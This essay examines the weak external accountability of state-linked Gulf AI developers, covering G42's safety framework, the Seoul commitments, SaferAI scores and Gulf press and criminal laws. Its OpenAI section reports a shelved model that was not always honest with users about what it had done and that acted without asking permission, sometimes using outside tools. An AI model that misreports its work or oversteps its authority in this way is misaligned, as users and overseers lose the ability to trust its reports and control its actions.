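# Missing external accountability for state-linked AI developers in autocracies

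## Who are the state-linked Gulf developers, and what is external accountability?

External accountability is the power of people outside a company to find out what the company did, make it public and impose consequences. It matters in artificial intelligence because the companies that build the most powerful systems have mostly written their own safety rules. They publicly promise to test their models for dangerous abilities and to hold back any model they cannot make safe. Reporters, departing employees, courts, regulators, shareholders and watchdog groups then have some chance of catching a company that breaks these promises.

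Four developers in the Gulf also build AI models, and at least one has published similar promises while facing far less of that scrutiny. G42, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) are in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Humain is in Saudi Arabia. All four are state-linked developers, meaning that a state or its funds own them, or members of a ruling family control them. Whether a safety promise from such a developer is as reliable as the same promise from a company in California depends largely on who could find out that the developer had broken it and what would happen next.

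### Detection, disclosure and sanction

An outside check is a source of external accountability, such as a newspaper, a court or a watchdog group. Its three jobs are detection (noticing a breach), disclosure (making it public) and sanction (imposing consequences for it). Few checks do all three, and a dispute from early 2024 shows how easily one job can be done without the others.

At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four large AI developers agreed to let the British government test their models before release. The agreement was voluntary and carried no penalty. The government's AI Safety Institute could detect a breach by noticing that a model had not arrived, but it was Politico that disclosed the problem. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* recounts Politico's report, from late April 2024, that three of the four had yet to give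 the access they had agreed to. A spokesperson for the responsible ministry said the newest voluntary promises "speak for themselves" when Computer Weekly asked whether such promises were enough.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is one example of a check that carries a sanction. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety policy and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. That is a small sum for a large AI company, but Politico can't impose any penalty. Many Western checks are like Politico's reporting in that they can expose a broken promise but do little else.

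### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Most of the promises at issue are in safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on how they will test for severe risks and what they will do if they find them. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first example that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers the twelve frameworks published by December 2025.

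Nine of the twelve rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR quotes, one threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If tests show that a model can do this, Anthropic has to tighten its protections. G42 also has thresholds for biological and cyber threats.

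Most companies published their frameworks after an international push. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were G42 and TII from the UAE, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. Four more companies joined later. The UK government named TII and Zhipu.ai before the better-known companies in its press release, as evidence that the agreement reached well beyond the West.

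The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, commits them to assess the risks of their models, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds. It also commits them not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot reduce its risks enough.

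The text is looser on openness to outsiders. Under paragraph VII, companies tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share the more detailed material with "trusted actors", including their home governments. Under paragraph VIII, they explain how, "if at all", governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in judging the risks of their models, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it. On a literal reading, a company could satisfy paragraph VIII by explaining that no outsider takes part. Under the heading on accountability, the companies promise internal governance, which means assigning roles, responsibilities and resources.

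A company's "home government" is the government of the country where it has its headquarters. Home governments receive confidential detail, and may also contribute test results and advise on where to set the thresholds. For Anthropic or Google, this is the US government, which has many interests of its own but did not found these companies and does not run them. For G42, it is the government of the UAE, whose national security adviser is G42's chairman. Confidential disclosure could partly make up for limited public openness, but G42 would be disclosing to its chairman's own colleagues.

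Not all of the original sixteen signatories kept their commitments. Ten of them, including G42, appear on METR's December 2025 list, but IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, TII and Zhipu.ai do not. TII's absence is not peculiar to the Gulf, since American, French, South Korean and Chinese companies are missing too. Anyone can detect the absence by comparing the two lists, but TII faces no penalty for it. MBZUAI was not one of the sixteen, and Humain did not yet exist when they signed.

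The Seoul commitments apply only to frontier models, meaning models about as capable as the strongest in existence. A signatory whose models are well behind the strongest can argue that most of the text does not bind it yet.

### Who owns and chairs the developers

Voters cannot remove the government in either the UAE or Saudi Arabia. The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each under a hereditary ruler, and the seven rulers choose the president from among themselves. By custom they choose the ruler of Abu Dhabi, who since 2022 has been Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan. The Federal National Council, which has forty members, discusses laws but cannot block them. Half its members are appointed, and the other half are elected by voters whom the rulers select. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy under King Salman, whose son Mohammed bin Salman is crown prince and prime minister. It has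 no national elections, and the king appoints the members of its consultative assembly. Neither state allows political parties. When a member of the ruling family chairs an AI developer, there is no opposition or independent parliament to open an inquiry into it.

**G42** is a technology group founded in 2018 that sells computing, cloud services and AI systems to governments and businesses. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi, the UAE president's brother and, since 2016, the country's national security adviser. Fortune (2024), in an Associated Press story, mentioned allegations of spying over the company's ties to a phone app identified as spyware.

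G42 is privately held. Its investors include Microsoft, the American private equity firm Silver Lake and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in April 2024 and took a board seat. The Abu Dhabi Media Office, an official outlet, reported that Sheikh Tahnoon, Mubadala's chief executive Khaldoon Al Mubarak, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Egon Durban of Silver Lake were among the participants in the board's year-end meeting for 2025. Americans therefore take part in board meetings, though a board seat does not amount to control. Control could still shift, as Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies so that G42 could keep buying American chips.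 They had made no final decision, and G42 declined to comment.

G42 is better known for its data centres than for its models. Its subsidiary Inception developed Jais, a family of Arabic and English language models, with MBZUAI and the American chip company Cerebras. The first version, in 2023, had 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Versions with up to 70 billion followed in 2024.

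TNW reports that in November 2025 the US government cleared G42 to buy 35,000 Nvidia GB300-class systems, then among the most advanced AI chips. G42 is building a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE on a campus in Abu Dhabi that is planned to reach five gigawatts. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, but in late October EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described them as expected rather than running.

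**The Technology Innovation Institute** is a government laboratory that belongs to the Advanced Technology Research Council, the Abu Dhabi government body for research and technology policy. The council's secretary general, Faisal Al Bannai, advises the UAE's president with the rank of minister and also chairs EDGE, a large defence group. Because the laboratory is part of the state, its ownership and political direction are simpler than G42's.

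TII is best known for its Falcon models, which it releases with open weights, so anyone can download, run and test them. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, was one of the largest open models when it appeared in September 2023. TII trained it on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon's cloud. TII's models since then have tended to be smaller. The largest in its Falcon-H1 series, released in May 2025, has 34 billion parameters.

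**MBZUAI** is a research university that the Abu Dhabi government founded in 2019 and named after the UAE's current president. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the Mubadala chief executive who sits on G42's board, has chaired its board of trustees. In September 2025 the university and G42 released K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model that specialises in step-by-step reasoning. They built it from an open model by the Chinese company Alibaba and served it on Cerebras hardware. MBZUAI and TII both release new versions often, so these 2025 figures indicate the scale of their work but may not describe their newest models.

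**Humain** is the youngest and fastest-growing of the four. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund announced it on 12 May 2025 as a company that the fund owns and the crown prince chairs (PIF, 2025). He also chairs the fund (PIF, 2026) and heads the government. In October 2025 the fund and Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, signed a non-binding plan for Aramco to take a significant minority stake while the fund keeps the majority, according to Zawya. Humain is also preparing to list on a stock exchange, though Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) gives no timetable or size for the offering. A listing would bring in shareholders from outside the state for the first time.

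Humain began with ALLaM, an Arabic language model. Its biggest release so far is humain-m3, a model with 428 billion parameters that came out in September 2026. Liu (2026), in *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model*, reported that humain-m3 is based on MiniMax-M3, an open model that the Chinese company MiniMax had released in June, and was trained further on more than a trillion tokens (fragments of words) of Arabic text. Humain commissioned humain-m3 and MiniMax delivered it, according to Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3*.

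Customers could try humain-m3 immediately as a research preview. Middle East AI News reported that Humain would release the weights publicly after "safety alignment and fine-tuning". By that account, the first customers got access before Humain had finished its safety work. Previews are common in the industry, and Humain may have had good reasons for this order. But METR's December 2025 list includes no framework from Humain, so outsiders had no published standard for judging the decision.

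Humain's computing capacity comes through several partnerships at once:

- With the American companies AMD and Cisco, Humain already has AMD chips serving customers in Saudi Arabia. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) puts the next stage at up to 250 megawatts from 2027, and the target at one gigawatt by 2030.
- With Nvidia, it plans up to 84 megawatts more, which EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) gives as about 27,000 chips, the first of them due in the last quarter of 2026.
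- On the Red Sea coast, Humain and the developer DataVolt have started building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026).

Most of this computing capacity is still planned or under construction. The gigawatt figures in press releases are ambitions, and the models a developer can train now depend on the chips it has already installed.

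### How far they stand from the frontier

None of the four developers has built a frontier model. The models from TII, MBZUAI and G42 are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Humain's is much larger, but its general ability comes mostly from MiniMax. By Humain's own figures, its model averages 89.37 per cent on seven Arabic tests, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the result holds up, it is a real achievement for Arabic speakers, but it shows little about the abilities that concern safety frameworks, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks.

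According to Alhamawi (2026), in *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*, an open-weight model with three trillion parameters, the largest in the world, will be "available in Saudi Arabia" in December 2026. That wording fits hosting another company's model at least as well as it fits training one. China's Moonshot AI had already released Kimi K3 in July, billed as the world's largest open-source model. Unless Humain shows that it trained the new model itself, the announcement is better evidence of its data centres than of its research.

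Frontier safety promises matter for these companies, which have no frontier models, mainly because they are acquiring the hardware to train them. California's SB 53 counts a model as a frontier model if its developer used more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train it. This test is cruder than the Seoul definition, which compares abilities, but it allows a rough calculation. A chip of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra generation, the kind Humain is to receive first, can perform about 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. In practice a training run might get 40 per cent of that, or 10<sup>15</sup>. At that rate, the 27,000 chips in the Nvidia expansion would together perform 2.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second and pass California's threshold in about 43 days.

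The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer. The 34 megawatts left for Humain would power about 11,000 chips, which would need about three and a half months. That is slow for a leading laboratory but feasible for a determined one. The calculation leaves out everything else a frontier model requires, above all experienced researchers, good data and many smaller experiments before the main run. Still, a shortage of computing power will soon be a poor reason to assume that a Gulf developer cannot try to train one.

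State-linked Gulf companies are also involved in frontier AI as hosts for other developers' models. G42 is building OpenAI's Stargate site in Abu Dhabi, and *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models will run on G42's computers for the UAE's state oil company. In Saudi Arabia, Humain has agreed to set aside at least 50 megawatts for the next models of Cohere, a Canadian developer and Seoul signatory, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute*. A host has to keep the hardware secure and control who enters the building. Eleven of the twelve frameworks on METR's list include measures to protect model weights from theft. When a model runs in a Gulf data centre, a state-linked company is responsible for part of that protection, so its safety practices can matter before it trains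 a frontier model of its own.

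## What has G42 promised, and what has it shown?

G42 published its Frontier AI Safety Framework on 6 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, which the Seoul signatories had accepted as their deadline. The company took advice from METR and SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. Eight months later, G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) gave the first account of how the company was applying its rules. The report describes a lot of procedure but contains no test results.

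### Risks and thresholds

The framework has two capability thresholds, one for biological weapons and one for cyberattacks. In the wording METR quotes, a model reaches the biological threshold if it could enable someone "with only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon, or if it could help design new biological weapons that would do substantially more damage. A model reaches the cyber threshold if it can automate powerful attacks on computer systems in a way that could cause "critical damage".

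The first part of the biological threshold is fairly concrete. Evaluators could recruit people who have taken one biology course and see how far they get with the model's help. The cyber threshold is harder to apply because the definition gives no measure of "powerful" or "critical". By comparison, the American start-up Magic includes in its cyber threshold a tenfold fall in what it costs an expert attacker to find new software flaws. Two evaluators could look at the same results for a G42 model and disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold, so an outsider would find it very hard to prove that it had.

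Unlike G42's framework, the American ones from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and AI that automates AI research. G42 lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation on its website as possible future additions. But G42 (2025) overstated the framework's scope in the press release that accompanied it, describing thresholds that already assess "autonomous decision-making risks", and repeated the description in the October report.

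### How G42 tests a model

G42 tests a model in two stages. In the first, it runs the model through benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, some public and some G42's own. If the model scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks than another company's model that evaluators have found to be definitively below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too.

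If the benchmarks cannot rule out a dangerous ability, G42 moves to in-depth tests. These include "capability elicitation", which means trying hard to bring out everything the model can do. Evaluators might retrain the model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, or give it software tools. Without this step, a test can miss a dangerous ability because the model refuses the request. G42 may also test models in the languages they were built for, such as Arabic or Hindi.

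The shortcut is sensible for a company well behind the frontier, since it avoids repeating expensive tests whose results are hardly in doubt. But it makes G42 dependent on other companies' testing, and it works only while G42 can compare its models with capable ones that are clearly safe. METR notes that in February 2025 OpenAI already described its deep research model, before safeguards, as close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Models have improved a great deal since then, so those still definitively below the threshold are increasingly old or small, and a large new model from G42 could well outscore them. If it did, the presumption would no longer apply, and G42 would have to do the in-depth tests itself.

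### Four levels of safeguards

G42 has two scales of safeguards, each with four levels. Deployment levels are meant to stop users from misusing a model, including by "jailbreaking" it (finding prompts that get around its safeguards). Security levels are meant to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights, which are its trained parameters. The table combines the aims that METR quotes from the framework with the measures that G42 lists on its website.

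| Level | Deployment | Security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards, for models with minimal dangerous abilities | No special measures; open release is possible |
| 2 | Real-time monitoring and prompt filtering, so that even a determined user cannot reliably obtain weapons advice | Access controls and simulated attacks, so that criminals, terrorists or state-sponsored groups are highly unlikely to obtain the weights |
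| 3 | Adversarial testing and phased release, to withstand sophisticated jailbreaks | Encryption and access that needs several people's approval, to withstand concerted theft attempts with state support |
| 4 | "Maximum" safeguards, to withstand concerted misuse with state support | "Maximum" safeguards, to withstand concerted theft attempts with state support |

Security levels 3 and 4 have almost identically worded aims, so it is unclear what the highest level would add. Both scales also focus on threats from people outside the company. Neither deals with misuse by G42's owners, who would not need to jailbreak or steal the model. This gap matters more because G42's chairman is also a national security adviser.

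G42 planned to introduce all this in three phases. The first six months were for setting up governance bodies, basic security and definitions of the dangerous abilities. Months six to twelve were for expanding the safeguards, monitoring and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The third phase, from month twelve on, is for continuous improvement and work with outsiders. If the first phase began when G42 published the framework, it ended in August 2025 and the second ended in February 2026.

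### If a model reached the biological threshold

Suppose G42 trains a much larger successor to Jais. In the first round of tests, the new model outscores every comparison model that evaluators have cleared, so G42 cannot presume that it is safe. In the second round, evaluators remove the model's refusals and give it tools. They find that the model has reached the threshold, because a first-year biology student could use it to get through the main steps of making a weapon.

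G42 now needs stronger safeguards, probably those at level 2. The framework says that once a model reaches a threshold, G42 will define a more advanced threshold with higher requirements. It gives level 3 as the example, which implies that the first threshold calls for level 2. At that level, G42 would have to monitor and filter what users ask, and tighten access to the weights. It presumably could not release the weights for download, because the framework mentions open release only at security level 1.

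If G42 cannot reach the deployment level its framework requires, it must restrict deployment, and if it cannot reach the required security level, it must pause further development of the model's capabilities. The word "must" makes this firmer than many clauses in other companies' frameworks. "Restrict" is vaguer, since it could mean cancelling the release or only limiting it to chosen customers. If security falls short, G42 has to pause development, but the wording METR quotes does not require it to withdraw the model from the market for that reason alone.

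The Frontier AI Governance Board, a group of four senior G42 staff, would make the decisions. It reviews risk assessments and decisions to escalate, investigates reports that the company has not complied with the framework, and refers serious cases to the Executive Leadership Committee. That committee also approves changes to the framework, so it could respond to a serious breach by changing the rule.

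In the October 2025 report, G42 describes different arrangements. A Frontier AI Governance & Sensitive Use Case Committee evaluates and approves frontier models, and a Responsible AI Team signs off projects. An Executive Council, which takes its authority from the chief executive, oversees the whole system. G42 does not mention the Frontier AI Governance Board in the report or explain whether the committee has replaced it. The committee may be the board under a new name. If its powers or members differ, this could be a silent revision, in which a company materially changes a framework without identifying the change in its own account of the revision.

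Under the October arrangements, if the team cannot reduce a project's risks to an acceptable level, the project does not go ahead. But a business leader who expects to depart from the Responsible AI Policy, the company's general rulebook, can seek approval in advance, and G42 can grant exceptions for a limited period. The report does not exclude frontier models from these exceptions.

Everything in this example happens inside G42. Outsiders would find out if G42 announced it, someone leaked it, or they could test the released model and discover the ability themselves.

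### The promises against the October 2025 report

The public must therefore rely mainly on G42's own reporting to learn whether the framework is working. The table compares what G42 promised in February 2025 with what it reported that October.

| Promise | Record in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| A framework before the Paris summit | Published on time |
| A board to oversee frontier models | Named in February; the report describes a committee with a different name |
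| Annual external review | Still in the future tense; no auditor, date or finding |
| Tests against the two thresholds | Testing methods described; no result for any model |
| A transparency report with "key safety insights and risk assessments" | Published, but with no completed risk assessment |
| A public leaderboard of cyber, chemical and biological risks | Launched in February; not mentioned in the report |

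G42 has changed its promise of an outside review as it has restated it. The framework promises an annual external review "to ensure adequacy", which would assess whether G42's rules are good enough by industry standards. The press release promises annual external reviews "to ensure compliance", which would check whether the company followed the rules. By October these had become "annual external governance audits". An expert could judge adequacy from the published text, but judging compliance requires access to test records and staff. A compliance review is therefore much more useful to outsiders, who cannot see either. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR quoted in March 2025 is clearer. It provides for a third party to assess, about once a year, whether the company kept to its main procedural commitments.

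G42 refers readers to later pages of the report for details of the audit process. Those pages mention efforts to incorporate external audits but do not specify the scope or the auditor. Neither the press release nor the report commits G42 to publishing an auditor's findings, so G42 could keep this promise in full without the public learning the results.

Still, G42 did not break a promise by using the future tense in October 2025, because the first annual review of a document published in February 2025 was not due until February 2026. G42 also said it would update the transparency report every year, so the second is due around October 2026. A completed audit and a second report would be much better evidence of what G42 does than a report written eight months after the February document.

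The state of the governance bodies in October is harder to excuse. G42 was due to set them up in the first phase, which should have ended two months earlier. The highest of them, the Executive Council, gives final approval to policies and oversees everything else. G42 wrote that it had settled the council's terms of reference and that the council was "ready to actively engage", which suggests that the council had not yet begun its work.

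G42 had set up other parts of the system. These included a repository that records every model it develops, with its risk assessments and tests, from the design phase onwards. G42 also had an anonymous hotline and a checklist of more than forty questions for AI bought from other companies. These are useful even if no outsider can see them yet, because an auditor who gained access would have records to inspect. G42 also planned to align with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Outside bodies can certify companies under this standard, but G42 did not commit to seeking certification.

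The report gives few figures, and none of them measures the safety of a model. One is that 92 per cent of full-time employees had completed basic training on AI risks and ethics. Most of the others describe a programme that employs Emiratis to prepare Arabic data. The programme had 130 annotators and had digitised more than 70,000 pages. G42 also promotes two leaderboards under the heading "independent AI evaluation". One ranks models on Arabic text and the other, from its sister company M42, on medical tasks. Both cover some aspects of safety, but neither tests for the dangerous abilities in the framework. They are also not independent in the usual sense, because G42 and its affiliates run them.

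G42's models are so far behind the frontier that the shortcut may have settled the question for all of them, which would be an innocent explanation for the missing threshold results. In that case, G42 could easily have published a few lines naming each model, its benchmark scores and the comparison model. This would have shown the process at work without revealing anything dangerous. Other developers have published more. METR points to biological or cyber evaluation results from Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, mostly in the documents that accompany their models.

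### SaferAI's scores

The most detailed comparison of the frameworks ranks G42 surprisingly high. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised March 2026), written for SaferAI, scores twelve companies on 65 criteria based on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0 per cent on a criterion it does not mention and 100 per cent on one it meets to the highest possible standard. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider".

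G42 scored 24 per cent, which put it third behind Anthropic (34 per cent) and OpenAI (33 per cent) and ahead of Google DeepMind (20 per cent). The median was 18 per cent. The standard was deliberately demanding, and even a framework that combined the best provisions of all twelve would score only 54 per cent. G42's text is better than most, but the texts are generally weak.

The overall score is the average of four equally weighted parts, and G42's lead over Google DeepMind comes entirely from one of them:

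| Part of the score | G42 | Google DeepMind | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Analysing risks | 18% | 21% | 17% |
| Treating risks | 24% | 27% | 21% |
| Governance | 38% | 12% | 20% |

Governance here covers who makes decisions, who challenges them, who audits them and what the company discloses. G42 came second to Anthropic, which scored 49 per cent. This means G42 did well at describing its internal oversight, but it is very difficult for outsiders to judge whether that oversight works. Google DeepMind scored higher than G42 on all three parts that deal with the risks themselves.

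G42's scores on individual criteria are just as uneven. It scored 90 per cent, the highest of any company, for describing how secure a model must be at each level. It scored no more than 25 per cent for having a clear policy to halt development when safeguards fall short, and 25 per cent for having outsiders verify its safeguards against misuse. No company scored higher on outside verification, and G42 has left such checks to its own discretion.

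SaferAI also helped write the framework it was scoring, which Stelling and colleagues disclose in a footnote. They published their reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism. But SaferAI's advice and its criteria presumably reflect the same ideas about good risk management, so a company that took the advice would tend to score well even if the assessors were fair. G42's third place therefore partly reflects how closely it followed SaferAI's advice, though the advice evidently did not raise its scores far above the median on the other three parts. I trust the broad finding that G42's text is competitive with Western ones more than I trust its exact rank.

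The larger limitation is that the study scores companies' written commitments, not their conduct. G42's score of 24 per cent would not change if it stopped following its framework. The paper acknowledges that this method may overrate a company that makes detailed commitments and then ignores them. It gives the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without the accompanying safety document even though its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. The study also does not test whether a promised process is any good. A company can earn credit for a threshold that is too high to catch anything, or for an audit by an unqualified auditor.

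### The other Gulf developers

G42 is the only Gulf developer among the twelve companies on both METR's list and SaferAI's. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) is the clearest case of a missing framework, because it promised to publish one when it signed the Seoul commitments. Stelling and colleagues name it among six signatories that have not done so, along with 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung are also absent from METR's list, but METR notes that both have published similar documents, which makes TII's failure to publish harder to excuse.

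MBZUAI made no such promise at Seoul, and it does not appear on either list. It has taken part in safety work by founding the Responsible AI Future Foundation in Abu Dhabi with G42 and Microsoft. G42 describes the foundation as a research institute independent of its founders, but research on responsible AI does not commit the university to anything when it releases a model. MBZUAI released K2 Think jointly with G42, and G42's October report does not state whether the framework applies to models G42 builds with a partner.

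Humain is not on either list. MiniMax, which delivered Humain's largest model, humain-m3, is one of the six signatories that have not produced the framework they promised.

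## What can journalists find out?

Reporters are often the first outsiders to learn how an AI company applies its safety promises. They have uncovered rushed tests, failed tests and cancelled products at OpenAI. They have also learned a good deal about the Gulf developers, but mostly about money, owners and deals with Americans.

### What reporters have learned about OpenAI

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o, launched in May, into about a week. A year earlier, OpenAI had promised the White House that it would test its models before release. The Post's sources were people inside the company, most of them unnamed, and one said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its staff. Within two weeks, five senators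 wrote to the company with questions about its safety practices, but GPT-4o stayed on the market.

OpenAI was the source for the most important stories of 2026. On 7 August it told Axios that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in Astra, an upcoming model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later it announced that it was pausing some of its model work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, which had just insisted that its own safeguards were good enough to continue.

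On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The newspaper had interviewed Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the record. As Zeff reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Jain said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI publicly confirmed the decision later that day (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

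By Jain's account, OpenAI tested a model, found that it fell short and held it back, which is what a safety framework is for. The Journal therefore did not catch the company breaking a promise, and its article did not prompt the decision, which OpenAI had already made. Readers had only the company's word for the test results, but they did get a named official, two specific failings and a date, which they can compare with what OpenAI does next. The Washington Post's story is better evidence that the press can act as an outside check, because it revealed something OpenAI would have preferred to keep quiet.

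A March 2026 story used both kinds of source. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI had indefinitely halted an "adult mode" for its chatbot. The company said it wanted long-term research on how intimate chats affect people, and unnamed sources gave details of the shelved model.

None of these stories led to a fine or a court order. The press detected and disclosed problems, and left it to legislators and OpenAI's customers and investors to impose penalties. Even this limited role depends on sources who are willing to talk and reporters who can publish what they hear.

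### Press freedom and the law in the Gulf

Reporters Without Borders ranks 180 countries by press freedom every year. In the 2026 index, the UAE rose from 164th to 158th but remains in the worst category, "very serious", according to State Media Monitor. Saudi Arabia fell fourteen places to 176th, according to France 24 (2026). In a summary on ReliefWeb, Reporters Without Borders blames the fall on repeated violence against journalists in 2025, including the execution of the columnist Turki al-Jasser.

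The United States is a poor standard for comparison, having dropped to 64th, between Botswana and Panama. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, quotes the index on a "deepening crisis" there. For this question, criminal law is more informative than the ranks, which combine politics, economics, law, social attitudes and safety, and were not designed to measure how well reporters can cover a technology company.

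| Country and law | Offence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, cybercrime law of 2021, article 52 | Spreading false news or rumours online, or reports that contradict official announcements | At least one year in prison and a fine of at least 100,000 dirhams (about $27,000); both minimums double if the material stirs up opinion against the authorities or appears during a crisis |
| UAE, cybercrime law, article 25 | Publishing material online to mock or damage the reputation of the state, its institutions or its leaders | Up to five years and up to 500,000 dirhams (about $136,000) |
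| UAE, cybercrime law, article 43 | Insulting people online or accusing them of something that exposes them to punishment or contempt | Prison, a fine of 250,000 to 500,000 dirhams, or both |
| UAE, penal code of 2021, article 178 | Collecting information without a permit in order to give it to a foreign state or organisation | Three to fifteen years |
| Saudi Arabia, cybercrime law of 2007, article 6 | Producing or sending material that harms public order, religious values, public morals or privacy | Up to five years and up to 3 million riyals ($800,000) |
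| Saudi Arabia, cybercrime law, article 3 | Defaming people by electronic means | Up to one year and up to 500,000 riyals (about $133,000) |
| Saudi Arabia, counter-terrorism law of 2017, article 30 | Portraying the king or crown prince in a way that brings religion or justice into disrepute | Five to ten years |
| Saudi Arabia, classified information law of 2011 | Disclosing classified documents or information | Up to twenty years, up to 1 million riyals (about $267,000), or both |

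Suppose an engineer at G42 has a record showing that a model reached the company's biological threshold and that managers released it anyway. If the engineer passes the record to a newspaper in New York, article 178 could apply, because it covers information whether or not the state has classified it. If a reporter in Abu Dhabi publishes the story, article 52 could apply, especially if an official outlet has already announced that the model is safe. If the story blames G42's chairman, who is also the country's national security adviser, articles 25 and 43 could also apply. A prosecutor might not bring any of these charges, but the reporter has to decide whether to publish before knowing that.

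A reporter in California with the same record would face a much smaller risk. OpenAI's chief executive could sue for defamation, but under American law a public figure has to prove that the newspaper knew the story was false or recklessly ignored the possibility.

In Saudi Arabia, a journalist who accused Humain's chairman of endangering the public would be accusing the crown prince, one of the two people article 30 specifically protects.

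### Who owns the newspapers

Most of the large newspapers in both countries belong to the state, to members of the ruling families or to companies close to them. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's vice-president and brother of G42's chairman, owns The National, the best-known English-language paper in Abu Dhabi, through his company International Media Investments. Al Ittihad, an Arabic daily, belongs to Abu Dhabi's state media group, and the government of Dubai owns Al Bayan and Emarat Al Youm. Gulf News and Khaleej Times have private shareholders, but they need government licences and work under the same criminal law.

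In Saudi Arabia, Arab News and Asharq Al-Awsat belong to the Saudi Research and Media Group, a listed company with long-standing ties to the royal family. The information ministry must approve the appointment of newspapers' chief editors.

These papers do print useful facts, such as The National's figure for the American customer's share of Humain's Nvidia expansion. But such facts come from announcements and executives, and printing them doesn't show that a paper would run a story that embarrasses its owner's family.

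The closure of Al Roeya, an Arabic newspaper that also belonged to International Media Investments, suggests that even an article about petrol prices can get journalists into trouble. In the summer of 2022 the paper published an article about Emiratis coping with high fuel prices, some of whom drove to Oman to fill their tanks more cheaply. The article disappeared from the website within hours. Managers questioned editors, and within weeks the company dismissed dozens of staff and closed the paper. The company said it had long planned to replace Al Roeya with an Arabic business service run with CNN, and it did launch one. The Associated Press, which reconstructed these events from former employees' accounts, could not prove that the article caused the closure, but journalists elsewhere in the country almost certainly noticed the timing.

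Some checks on G42 don't require leaked information. A local newspaper could have compared two public documents and pointed out that G42's press release overstated the scope of its framework. But its editors would have had little to gain from doing so, and newspapers in such a market are most likely to repeat the press release.

### The hidden stake in World Liberty Financial

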